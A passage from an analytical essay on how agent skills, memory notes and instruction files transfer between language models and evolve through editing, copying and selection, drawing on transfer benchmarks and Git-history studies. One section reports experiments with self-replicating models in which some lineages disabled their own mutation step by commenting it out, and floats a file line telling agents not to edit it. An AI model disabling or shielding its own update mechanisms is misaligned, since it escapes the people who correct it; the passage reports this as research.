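|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (web questions) | 90.2 | 31 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 98.8 | 147 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 80.1 | 74 |
| ALFWorld | 92.4 | 162 |
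| LiveMath (mathematics) | 48.9 | 61 |
| OfficeQA (long reports) | 77.4 | 86 |

A figure above 100% means the skill helped GPT-5.4-mini more than it helped GPT-5.5. On SearchQA, GPT-5.4-mini already scored 75.9% without a skill, so retention could be 90.2% even though less than a third of the gain carried over. The ALFWorld ratio is unreliable because GPT-5.5 gained only six points there, and all the no-skill scores come from a different paper. Still, the skills clearly helped GPT-5.4-mini on most of these tests, which retention alone couldn't have shown.

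### One set of skills and four new readers

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) makes it possible to compare a borrowed skill with one fitted to the model reading it. A model drafts a skill for a single task, an agent attempts the task with it, and a program checks the result. If the attempt fails, a model edits the skill to fix what went wrong, and this repeats until the agent succeeds or the skill has been revised three times. In one task, an agent had to speed up an online shop. With the first draft of the skill, the checkout took 916 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The revised skill included an instruction to measure where the delay arose before changing anything, and the agent then succeeded.

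The researchers gave the finished GPT-5.5 skills to four other models. They also repeated the whole process with each of those models as the reader. By default GPT-5.5 wrote the skills in both cases, so a reader's "own" skill is one that GPT-5.5 revised in response to that reader's failures. The table counts successes on 57 tasks:

| Reader | No skill | Own revised skill | Skill from GPT-5.5 | Share of own-skill gain recovered |
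|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 41 | 33 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 38 | 27 | 54% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 26 | 11 | 25% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 33 | 19 | 18% |

Opus 4.7 gains 25 successes from its own skill and 17 from the transferred skill, or 68% as many. All four models did better with the transferred skills than without them, though Kimi's gain of three successes could easily be luck. Opus and Kimi both solved 16 tasks without help, so the difference in their gains from the same texts isn't due to how much room each had for improvement. The researchers suggest that it depends on how well a model follows the habits of tool use and checking that a skill assumes.

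The choice of tasks favours the transferred skills. GPT-5.5 had solved all 57, so most of the skills that had failed with their original reader were left out. This bias is probably modest. The 57 tasks appear to be part of the full set of 86 in SkillsBench, the benchmark behind the main results, because each model solved the same number without skills in both sets. If the models had solved none of the other 29 with the transferred skills, the shares would fall only to 61%, 48%, 24% and 14%, in the order of the table.

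Another bias works in the opposite direction and could put the shares in the table well below the real ones. A reader's own skill is the best of up to four versions, each tested on the same task that the researchers then count, so some of its successes will be luck. If an agent had a 30% chance of success on every attempt and the revisions changed nothing, it would still succeed at least once in four attempts 76% of the time. The transferred skill stayed fixed, so it didn't get these extra chances.

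### Splitting a writer-by-reader table

All the transferred skills came from GPT-5.5, so we can't tell whether Kimi gained little because those skills suit it badly or because it makes poor use of any borrowed skill. Separating these explanations would require testing several models on skills written by each of several models.

Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCraft*, ran such a test with versions of Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax. While working on eight hard tasks, each model saved useful sequences of tool calls as code, called skills, and then all four models used each other's skills. Every model used fewer tokens with Claude's skills than with MiniMax's. Compared with using no skills, Claude's reduced token use by 54% to 81%, while the results with MiniMax's ranged from an 18% reduction to a 48% increase.

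The success rates are harder to interpret. All four readers completed all eight tasks with Claude's skills, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the eight they could complete without skills. On the benchmark's full set of 21 hard tasks, Claude solved 20 without skills, and a model with that success rate would complete eight out of eight about two-thirds of the time. GLM solved only 12 of the 21, so the skills are much more likely to have contributed to its perfect score.

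Tang and colleagues published enough numbers to separate the influences. Their method keeps a wiki of recurring problems, uses it to propose changes to a skill, and accepts a change only if it improves scores on a separate set of tasks. Three of their models served as both writers and readers. The table shows each reader's change in score, in percentage points, compared with having no skill:

| Test and reader | Skill by Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill by Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill by Gemini-3.5-Flash |
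|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath, Qwen-3.5-4B | +20.6 | +30.6 | +33.5 |
| LiveMath, Qwen-3.6-27B | +28.7 | +28.0 | +31.2 |
| LiveMath, Gemini-3.5-Flash | +34.5 | +40.9 | +39.6 |
| Spreadsheets, Qwen-3.5-4B | +6.5 | +18.4 | +8.4 |
| Spreadsheets, Qwen-3.6-27B | −0.2 | +40.9 | +35.2 |
| Spreadsheets, Gemini-3.5-Flash | −32.4 | +12.9 | +26.1 |

Each gain $G_{wr}$, for writer $w$ and reader $r$, splits into four parts:

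$$G_{wr} = \mu + \alpha_w + \beta_r + \gamma_{wr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all nine gains on a test. The text effect $\alpha_w$ is the average gain from writer $w$'s skill across all readers, minus $\mu$. The reader effect $\beta_r$ is reader $r$'s average gain across all skills, minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{wr}$ is the rest of the gain for a particular pairing of text and reader.

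Gemini lost 32.4 points when it read Qwen-3.5-4B's spreadsheet skill. The average spreadsheet gain (12.9), the skill's text effect (−21.6) and Gemini's reader effect (−10.7) add up to an expected loss of 19.4 points. The remaining −13.0 is the interaction between the text and the reader.

These parts affect heredity differently. A file's text effect is the same for every reader, so a file that beats its rivals because of this effect under one model should also beat them under the next. Selection can build on such differences. A reader effect raises or lowers the gains from all files equally, so it doesn't change which file is best. An advantage that comes from the interaction between text and reader may disappear when the model changes.

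We can put a number on this. Suppose that developers copy many files exactly, that the old model reads the originals, and that the new model reads the copies. If text effects vary between files with variance $\sigma_\alpha^2$, and interactions vary independently for each reader with variance $\sigma_\gamma^2$, then the correlation between an original's gain and its copy's gain is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2}$$

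When the two variances are equal, $\rho$ is 0.5. A file that was ten points better than average under the old model would be about five points better than average under the new one, with the same wording. The reader effect doesn't affect this comparison because it moves every copy by the same amount.

On LiveMath, the interactions are small, at most 3.6 points, but so are the text effects, which range from −4.0 to +2.8. Every reader does much better with a skill than without one, but which model wrote the skill matters much less. Selection among these skills would therefore have little variation in benefit to act on, even though the benefits are large. Cultural attraction is a natural explanation, since three models working separately produced skills of about the same value.

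On spreadsheets, the text effects range from −21.6 to +11.2 and the interactions reach 17.0. Qwen-3.5-4B's skill is still the worst of the three for every reader, including Qwen-3.5-4B itself, and only the order of the other two depends on the reader. Each figure is an average over three complete runs of the method, so the table compares what writers typically produce but doesn't show how much the skills from a single writer differ. That variation could matter as much to selection.

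### Borrowed and self-made text

Tang and colleagues emphasise that a model can do better with another model's skills than with its own. On spreadsheets, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 21.1% with its own skill and 33.0% with the one from Qwen-3.6-27B. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their coding agents used general notes from earlier tasks. GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% on three benchmarks without notes, 51.8% with DeepSeek V3.2's notes, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 54.3% with its own. DeepSeek also did best with its own notes, while Qwen3-Coder did equally well with its own and GPT-5-mini's.

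The two results are compatible because a model's skills can be poor in general and still suit that model better than they suit others. The measure of this advantage is the average interaction in the table's cells where the writer and reader are the same model. On spreadsheets the advantage is large, at +11.6 points, but Qwen-3.5-4B does better with Qwen-3.6-27B's skill because the difference in quality between the two skills is even larger. On LiveMath the average is −2.6 points, which is close to zero.

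Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek on each other's notes, so we can calculate a home advantage for the pair. It is about 0.9 points, which might be chance, since the study used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark. Their models also seem to write notes of more equal quality than Tang and colleagues' models do, in which case even a small home advantage is enough for a model to do best with its own notes.

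Chen and colleagues offer a weaker argument that a borrowed skill can beat a self-made one. Claude saved 69.2% of its tokens with Gemini's skills, while Gemini saved only 14.8% with the same skills. To support their claim, they would instead have to compare how one model performs with its own skills and with borrowed ones. Their comparison is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the creator of a skill matters more than the model that uses it, since changing the model that used the skills made a difference of 54 percentage points.

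*SKILLREVISE* suggests that home advantage can come from an editor repeatedly correcting a particular reader's mistakes, even if that reader wrote none of the skill. GPT-5.5 wrote all the skills, but readers solved 8 to 15 more tasks with skills revised in response to their own failures than with skills revised in response to another model's. Retries account for only part of this difference.

If so, working from several models' mistakes should produce text that transfers better to other models. Belikova and colleagues tested this by developing skills from records of several models' runs. These skills reached 73.1% in tests across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's runs. They fixed the number of records for each run of the process, so the amount of experience shouldn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a mistake made by many models usually reflects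 something difficult about the task, while a mistake made by only one may be a habit of that model. An editor who sees all the records can concentrate on the shared mistakes.

Plant breeders test a variety in several regions before releasing it. An AGENTS.md file that both Codex and Claude Code read may go through a similar process without anyone planning it, provided that developers correct the file after either agent's failures. Such a file should have a larger text effect and smaller interactions than one that only one agent has read. Belikova and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, but they measure overall accuracy and don't separate the text effect from the interactions.

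### Code, facts and general advice

Code depends least on which model reads it, because a program runs it. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn successful runs of ALFWorld tasks into a library of five Python functions. One pattern in such runs is to search a list of places, opening whatever can be opened, until the agent finds the object. Six models then tried 134 new tasks, and their success rates ranged from 54.5% to 96.3% without the library and from 91.0% to 99.3% with it.

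Success with the library thus varies little between models, which makes its norm of reaction nearly flat. In GPT-4o's runs, one function call replaced 5.6 basic actions on average and up to 33. The model chooses when to call a function and what to look for, but Python runs the rest the same way whichever model called it. Weaker models still gained more from the library, because they succeeded less often without it.

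The results were weaker on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The library had 20 functions, and the gains ranged from zero for GPT-4o-mini to 8.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B. With GPT-4o, 21.5% of the function calls produced an error. A function that works in a simulated house, where the same action always has the same result, may fail on a website that responds in ways its writer didn't foresee. MiniMax's poor results in *SkillCraft* also show that a new model that reuses code inherits its faults as reliably as its strengths.

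Guo and colleagues also compared code with prose. GPT-4o succeeded on 97.0% of ALFWorld tasks when it read the procedures as written descriptions, 99.3% when it read them as code, and 96.3% with no skills. These differences amount to a handful of tasks, and the comparison used only one reader model, so it doesn't show whether code transfers better than prose.

Facts about a particular project should transfer well for a different reason. No model would know about the client's request for serial tests until March 3 without the note, but almost any competent model could comply after reading it. Comparison with the no-file control should therefore show a large effect for every model until the date passes. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their agents could use notes only from other benchmarks, whose project facts would be useless for the current task.

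Most of what transferred between the benchmarks was advice on how to work. GPT-5 classified how the notes had helped on tasks that an agent failed without them and solved with them. Most of the help concerned habits such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes and writing a quick test. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. General notes also worked better than raw records. With three attempts at each task, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks with no memory, 53.4% with records of commands and their results, and 56.0% with general notes.

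In one example, an agent followed a saved run from another task step by step and stopped with an error. It succeeded when given a general note to check how the program would judge its answer. The note transferred because it contained so little about the original task. But this was transfer between tasks with the same model, not between models. "Inspect, edit, then test" is useful in almost any project, so a newer model will probably do it without being told. General advice may therefore stay in files long after the no-file control would show that it no longer has an effect.

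The ALFWorld skills that Tang and colleagues studied helped one model much more than another. Qwen-3.6-27B repeatedly picked up an object, examined it and put it back, and one of its skills included a rule never to return an item to the place it came from. Qwen-3.6-27B's ALFWorld skills raised Qwen-3.5-4B's success rate by 32.6 points but Gemini's by only 0.9. Gemini was already completing most of the tasks, so it probably had little need for a rule against looping.

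Workarounds for one model's weaknesses can hinder another model. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-4B's spreadsheet skill hurt Gemini so badly because it recommended single-line Python commands and special rules for converting text. These prevented errors by the small model but kept Gemini from writing one complete script. The skill also broke the work into so many checks that Gemini could run out of permitted steps before finishing.

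So what a text is about may matter more than whether it is code or prose. Text about the task or project should stay useful while these remain the same, unless a new model can easily work out the information itself. Text that compensates for one model's tendencies is likely to lose its value when that model is replaced. The same instruction file can contain both kinds, and the wording may not show which is which. "Use short commands" might be a workaround for a model that makes mistakes in long ones, or it might reflect a limit in the project's tools.

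### Successive versions of a model

Most of these studies exchange text between models released at about the same time. A text might lose less of its usefulness in an upgrade than in a switch to another company's model, since successive versions probably share much of their training. It might also lose more, because a more capable successor needs less of the help that the text provides.

Guo and colleagues' results include one transfer in the right order, from GPT-4o to the later GPT-5-chat. The library stayed the same, and each model also worked without it:

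| Test and reader | Without the library (%) | With the library (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o | 96.3 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-chat | 91.0 | 98.5 | 7.5 |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 23.9 | 29.1 | 5.2 |
| WebArena, GPT-5-chat | 32.5 | 37.0 | 4.5 |

On WebArena, the skill library helped GPT-5-chat almost as much as it helped GPT-4o. On ALFWorld, it helped GPT-5-chat more, partly because GPT-4o had so little room to improve. Without the library, GPT-5-chat did worse there than GPT-4o, but the library nearly closed the gap, so a team that kept its library when it upgraded would hardly have noticed the drop.

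But on WebArena, GPT-5-chat without the library did better than GPT-4o with it, so the upgrade raised the score more than the inherited code did. GPT-5-mini, from the same generation as GPT-5-chat, also scored 32.5% without the library but gained only 1.2 points from it. A text can thus keep most of its effect after an upgrade to one model in a family and lose most of it after an upgrade to another. The transfer in *SKILLADAM* is from GPT-5.5 to the older and smaller GPT-5.4-mini, so it is more relevant to a team that wants to save money than to one that is upgrading.

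Anthropic's audit command looks for instructions written for older models, on the assumption that some will no longer be useful. A team could apply the no-file control to each line, removing it and running the agent again, but this takes many runs. To detect a drop from 90% to 80% in how often an agent does something, at the usual standards of statistical confidence, a team needs about 200 runs with the line and 200 without it. Removing one line at a time can also mislead, because if two lines give the same instruction, neither will seem to have any effect. Few teams are likely to do this for every line at every upgrade, so an instruction that no longer does anything can easily stay in the file and pass into its copies.

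## Where new versions of the text come from

Selection can remove a useless instruction only if someone or something produces versions of the file that lack it and do better. Most new versions of stored text begin with an attempt to solve a problem, whereas genetic mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs.

### Four sources of change

People make many of the changes by hand. For example, a developer who sees the agent run the database tests in parallel might add a line telling it not to. One person usually makes nearly all the edits to a file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* reports that, by its measure of ownership, the leading author accounts on average for 96% of an AGENTS.md file and 91% of a CLAUDE.md file.

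Agents also write down lessons from their own work. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of agents that modify themselves, represent a new memory as

$$m_t = \mathrm{Abstract}(o_t,\ \zeta_t,\ r_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observed, $\zeta_t$ is the task, and $r_t$ is feedback, such as a score or a written criticism. Success or failure therefore shapes a note before it has any rivals. Some agents write a summary after every attempt, whether it succeeded or not. Others save useful sequences of steps while they work, or extract strategies only from successful attempts. An agent that learns only from successes may record that one worker is enough but never that four workers cause failures.

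Merging can produce advice that none of the original notes contained. Suppose a store holds two notes, "the order tests share a database" and "the invoice tests fail at random". A model might combine them into "run all tests that use a database one at a time", which may be a good generalisation or a false one. If the model discards the original notes, one new variant replaces two old ones.

Almost all copying errors happen when models write text out again. These errors serve no purpose, but they aren't necessarily random. *Culture without copying or selection* uses the term "convergent transformation" for changes that make some altered forms more likely than others, though not necessarily better, and compares it to biases in genetic mutation. A model that tends to expand short rules into paragraphs would have such a bias, even if the longer versions were no more useful.

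### Edit histories of instruction files

Git keeps a record of each commit, or saved set of changes. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, used these records to study 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects:

| Tool | Files | Commits | Files with more than one commit (%) | Median gap between commits (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 922 | 5,655 | 67.0 | 23.8 |
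| OpenAI Codex | 694 | 2,767 | 59.4 | 22.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 687 | 2,237 | 59.8 | 68.0 |

Most files changed after their creation, but the gaps between commits make the typical file seem to be edited more often than it is, because frequently edited files contribute more gaps. A file with two commits contributes one gap, while a file with 41 contributes 40. In a random sample of 100 commits made after a file's creation, 58 came from files with more than five commits each.

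The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, or about 12% of the length of the median file. For all three tools, the median number of words deleted was under 15. Two inspectors labelled the 100 sampled commits by hand, and a third settled the 34 on which they disagreed. A commit could have several labels. Sixty-six commits added instructions and 32 revised existing ones, while the inspectors used their labels for deletion 19 times. Eight commits did not change the instructions themselves. One revision corrected the command `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`, and one deletion removed a rule about wrapping paragraphs at 80 characters.

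If we treat each rule as the unit, a revision is a mutation of an existing rule, but an addition brings in a rule with no parent in the file. In this sample, commits with additions were about twice as common as commits with revisions. A file therefore resembles an island gaining species by immigration more than a genome accumulating mutations. Some new rules may have ancestors in other projects, but Zarzycki found that only 3.4% of instruction sets share a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners, which suggests that developers don't often paste long passages from a common source.

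Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers mostly update files as new requirements come up, rather than in quick rounds of trial and error. Revisions followed the previous commit by a median of 54.5 hours, longer than additions or deletions did. But Git records only the versions a developer commits. If someone tried six wordings in an afternoon and committed only the last, the history would not include the other five.

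It is also hard to tell how many of the edits come from agents. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched instruction files carried an agent's mark, and 36.4% of instruction sets had a marked edit after their creation. The marks mainly identify Claude Code. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the instructions built into coding agents, found that 492 of 493 captured versions of Claude Code contained an instruction for the model to credit itself in commit messages, while the three other agents compared on this point had no such instruction. The true share of commits made by agents is therefore probably higher, although a mark doesn't show which words the agent wrote.

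### Guided variation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution in the 1980s, used the term "guided variation" for purposeful change of this kind. As Acerbi and Mesoudi describe the model, people improve a trait through trial and error or reasoning, and others then learn the improved version from them. Learners choose their teachers at random, so no version has an advantage in being passed on, and the population changes because people modify the trait themselves.

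Suppose ten projects have identical instruction files that say to run the database tests in parallel. The tests fail in every project, and someone corrects the line in each file. All ten files now give the opposite advice, although nobody copied one file more than another or threw one away. Selection couldn't have caused this change, because there were no differences between the files to select among.

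The difference is easy to see in equations. Let $p$ be the share of files that contain a useful rule. If each file with the rule leaves $1+s$ copies for every copy left by a file without it, selection changes the share by

$$\Delta p = \frac{s\,p(1-p)}{1+sp}$$

If developers instead add the rule to a fraction $g$ of the files that lack it, then

$$\Delta p = g(1-p)$$

When no file has the rule, selection has no effect and guided variation is fastest. This is one reason to expect culture to change faster than genes do. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* describes this expectation as widespread but supported only by anecdotes.

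Guided variation makes a population uniform only if everyone makes changes in the same direction. Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss prehistoric arrowheads, which fall into a few uniform types in Nevada but vary widely in California. The archaeologists Bettinger and Eerkens proposed that hunters in Nevada copied their most successful or prestigious peers, while makers in California each modified their own designs by trial and error. A later laboratory experiment confirmed that these two ways of learning can produce these patterns. Instruction files may vary like the Californian arrowheads, since each project has its own faults to correct.

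### Whether memory inheritance is Lamarckian

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he developed at the forge, however, because building muscle doesn't change the genes he passes on. Lin, Deng and colleagues argue that agents' evolution is Lamarckian, while biological evolution is Darwinian, because an agent's experiences go directly to its descendants.

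The claim is right if the agent is counted as the individual. During a session, an agent discovers that the tests pass with one worker and writes this down. A successor reads the note and uses one worker from the start. A behaviour the first agent acquired has become part of the text the second inherits, much as if the blacksmith's exercise had rewritten his genes.

If the individual is the note, the same event is a mutation, because someone changed the inherited text itself and later copies carry the change. It is a mutation even though whoever made the change had a purpose.

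There may also be no inheritance at all. Lin, Deng and colleagues compare agents with biology and observe that agents typically update their state in place instead of producing a separate new version. An agent that revises its own notes has learned something, but it has not produced offspring, which both Lamarck's and Darwin's theories require. The term "Lamarckian" fits better when a company starts new agents from a snapshot of an old one's memory.

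The survey also states that memories pass to descendants "without recombination or dilution", which is true of a copied snapshot but not of consolidated notes. A forgotten memory can also return without a person restoring it, as in the example of the rediscovered note about the faulty tests.

Selection can operate even when inheritance is Lamarckian. Darwin himself accepted that some acquired traits are inherited. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* describes cultural inheritance as Lamarckian, because people modify what they learn before they pass it on, but still classes cultural evolution as Darwinian.

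### What directed variation leaves for selection to explain

Other writers treat the two as alternatives. Rainey calls the retraining of whole models non-Darwinian. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, considers a model that copies its weights and then trains the copy on text that it inherits and varies. He suggests calling this "Lamarckian self-modification" and doesn't count it as Darwinian evolution.

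The best argument for separating them is about explanation. Darwin showed how eyes could come to suit their function without anyone planning them. If a developer knows that one worker will fix the tests and writes that in a file, her knowledge explains why the rule works. If that file is copied more often than other files, the copying may explain why the rule is common, but not why it works.

On the opposing view, which is Godfrey-Smith's, directed variation leaves the Darwinian conditions intact but can reduce how much of the result selection explains. An equation that George Price published in 1970 divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

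$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference between its offspring and itself. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes made between parent and offspring. For a rule that a file either has or lacks, $z$ is 1 or 0. Suppose that files with the rule leave 5% more copies, and that developers add it to 5% of the copies that lack it:

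| Files with the rule at the start | Gain from selection (points) | Gain from edits (points) | Selection's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 4.9 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 47% |

While the rule is rare, edits account for almost all of its spread. If developers added it to only 0.5% of the copies, selection's share at the halfway point would rise from 33% to 83%. So there is no general answer to how Darwinian such a population is, and the answer for a single rule can change as it spreads. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* similarly argues that one can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include culture, and that what matters is whether doing so helps.

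The view that selection's share shrinks is more convincing, partly because a purposeful edit can still fail. An edit that corrects one model's bad habit meets a need while that model is in use. The next model may not have the habit, so the edit could help, do nothing or do harm. The small model's spreadsheet skill that lowered Gemini's score by 32 points was full of sensible fixes for the small model's mistakes. A change of model can thus make directed variation nearly blind, which makes people's choices of which files to keep and copy matter more.

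### Whether stored entries grow alike

Selection also needs new differences to keep arising. An agent whose old notes influence its new ones might end up with many versions of the same note. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) attribute this idea to Zhang and colleagues, who used it to explain why self-written memories eventually stop helping. Gupta and colleagues tested whether growing similarity between notes predicts the decline, using 805 snapshots of memory stores from 13 memory methods that Zhang's group had released.

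To compare entries, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then calculated the average similarity between all pairs of entries in a store:

$$\rho = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of entries and $\cos(e_i, e_j)$ is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In their main analysis, neither $\rho$ nor any of 13 other measures reliably changed before accuracy fell.

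A secondary analysis found entries growing more alike, but only locally. In 51 series of snapshots, the average distance from an entry to its nearest neighbour shrank, typically 50 tasks before the first checkpoint after peak accuracy. Average similarity across the whole store showed no such lead, though the researchers could identify a rise and compare its timing in only 16 series. The number of entries also rose 50 tasks before the same checkpoint, so the shrinking distance gave no earlier warning than the size of the store.

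A store of notes can become locally crowded without losing variety. If 10 points are scattered at random around a circle one metre in circumference, each point is on average 5 centimetres from its nearest neighbour. With 100 points, that distance falls to 5 millimetres, but two points picked at random are still 25 centimetres apart on average, measured around the circle. In the same way, a store that keeps growing will acquire close pairs even if new notes are as varied as the old ones.

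The snapshots support the claim that stores of self-written memory fill up with near-duplicates, which give selection little to choose between. This doesn't mean that the memory becomes uniform, because the store as a whole may stay varied. The evidence is also uneven, because 45 of the 51 series come from two test environments, AppWorld and WebShop.

### Perfect copying in self-replicating models

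At the opposite extreme, a lineage can run out of variation because it copies itself too well. Hintze studied this with tiny language models that reproduce. When prompted, each model outputs a string of text that serves as its genome. A surrounding system runs the string as a program, which trains a new model to output the same string. Because the model samples its output from the probabilities it has learned, it sometimes makes mistakes. Its descendants inherit any mistakes that don't break the program.

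Hintze started one population with a poor copier. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. In each generation, 100 models competed for a fixed amount of computing. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Selection had improved the replicators, but it had also removed most of the variation needed for further improvement.

In another experiment, models passed on their weights directly. Each model wrote a program that copied the weights and changed a few of them at random. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out as damage accumulated, but 12 stopped mutating. In each of the 12, models had begun to write a `#` in the line that made the random changes, which turned the rest of the line into a comment that the computer ignores. These models could no longer adapt, but they took over because none of their offspring had harmful mutations. When Hintze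 gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 new populations died out.

Instruction files are copied almost perfectly, but they keep changing because editors revise them. Hintze's most successful lineage similarly varied only the 64 letters that controlled its behaviour in a simple block-catching game, and copied the rest of its genome with few errors. After 107 steps it played perfectly. An agent that edits one line of a file and leaves the rest untouched also copies most of the text accurately and varies only a chosen part.

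A file could still stop changing if it contained a line such as "Do not edit this file" and agents obeyed it. The line would work like the `#`, and copies of the file would carry the same protection. Selection would probably favour it less strongly than it favoured the `#`, since most edits don't break a file, and a person can always delete the line. More commonly, a file stops changing because nobody edits it. A third of the Claude Code files in *Agent READMEs* had only one commit, so they had produced no new versions.

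Exact copying also preserves useless text. In one of Hintze's lineages, the genome included a short story that had no effect on the models, and selection favoured copying that used fewer resources. Over 300 steps the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. A useless instruction would probably shrink in the same way in notes that a model keeps rewriting, but Git would copy it intact until someone deleted it.

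## What decides which text is kept

Deleting or copying text counts as selection only if the outcome depends on how the texts differ. Git preserves useful and useless instructions equally well, so it does not select between them. Similarly, if a developer deletes half the notes in a folder at random, which notes survive does not depend on what they contain.

In Price's equation, any trait can be associated with leaving more descendants, whether or not it is useful. A program that drops the longest notes, for example, selects for brevity, which helps the agent only if the shorter notes are also better. Stored text passes through several such filters, each favouring a different property.

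### What each filter favours

Retrieval comes first, because a note that no agent loads can't affect anything. Some systems let the model choose from a list of titles or descriptions, while others compare the embedding of the task with the embeddings of the notes. Both methods favour text that looks relevant. A note headed "Order tests share a database" will probably load when a task involves those tests, but the same advice headed "Tuesday's debugging" may not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how these systems fail, separates failures to retrieve information from failures to use it. A badly headed note fails at retrieval, so no agent tries its advice.

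Codex ranks memories by how often agents cite them, so retrieval also affects which ones last. Notes in the summary that loads at the start of a session have more chances of being cited than other notes, and those with an early lead in citations could keep it. Citation counts can also miss memories that agents use without citing. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents running on Claude models used an outdated path in 133 runs but cited the instruction file beforehand in only two of them. Codex's agents routinely cite memories, so its counts probably miss a smaller share of use.

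When an agent prunes its own notes, it favours those its model rates as useful. The rating usually comes from reading a note rather than from doing the task with and without it. This can work well, as when Zhang and colleagues' agents chose to keep mostly raw records, but mistakes may be permanent. Jarmak recommends keeping an unaltered record and deriving the notes from it, because text dropped when a model rewrites a store in place cannot be recovered.

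Size limits favour notes that are more useful per line. If an index has three lines left, three one-line notes that would each save an agent three minutes a week should be chosen over a three-line note that would save six. Position matters too, since Claude Code loads only the start of a long memory index. But a limit only forces a choice, and whoever makes it may choose well or badly. A model can also avoid choosing by merging entries.

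Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared project, favour text that seems right to someone who knows the code, but they may not reject much. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that maintainers accept 84% of the changes that agents propose. That figure isn't specific to instruction files, but it gives an idea of how strong such a filter can be. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve and maintainers reject the worst 16%, the average accepted change will be only about 0.29 standard deviations better than the average proposal. Picking the best of ten proposals would gain about 1.5 standard deviations.

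Teams that choose text by benchmark tend to keep whatever raises the score on the chosen tasks. This depends more directly on the text's effect than the other filters do, but small tests are noisy. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks with one version of a file and 55% with another. A team that runs each version on 17 tasks and keeps the higher scorer, breaking ties with a coin flip, will keep the better version about 62% of the time. With 200 tasks, it will do so about 84% of the time. The tasks also have to resemble the real work. Jarmak describes how a score can keep rising after the quality it was meant to measure has peaked.

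When users copy from one another, they tend to copy the most visible text. The clearest case is forking, since each fork of a popular project also copies its instruction file. Users who pick a skill from a public collection may favour one that works, but only if they try it or hear from people who have. More than 60,000 open-source projects have instruction files of this kind, according to figures from the format's website cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Few of these files share paragraphs, so developers seem to copy the practice of having a file more than any particular file.

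### Text that stays because nobody deletes it

A file can also last without passing any filter. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that teams had committed 73.8% of their AI configuration files once and never modified them. In the open-source projects of *Agent READMEs*, only about a third of Claude Code files had a single commit. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the company sample also covers skills, commands and other kinds of file, and some of its files may have been too new to need changes.

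Suppose every line in an instruction file has a 2% chance of deletion each month, regardless of its content. After 18 months, which is longer than Sonnet 4.5 was available, about 70% of the lines would remain. Their survival through a change of model would not be evidence of their quality. To show selection, we would have to find that some lines are deleted sooner than others because of their content.

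Lines that have become false are a good test of whether teams keep text for its usefulness, since teams that do should remove such lines sooner. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for false lines in 612 instruction files from 356 repositories. A program extracted the names of functions, files and other code elements from the current version of each instruction file, then checked whether each name was in the code when the file was first committed and whether it was still there. Of the 18,048 names that were in the code originally, the program flagged 230 as gone, and 23.0% of the repositories had at least one of these. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and found that only 32 were actually stale.

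By that measure, under 1% of the references are truly stale. That figure doesn't show how well teams maintain their files, because the program started from each file's current version and couldn't count stale references that someone had already removed. We don't know whether 230 is most of the references that ever went stale or a small remainder. A better study would follow true and false lines from the same date and compare how fast each kind disappears.

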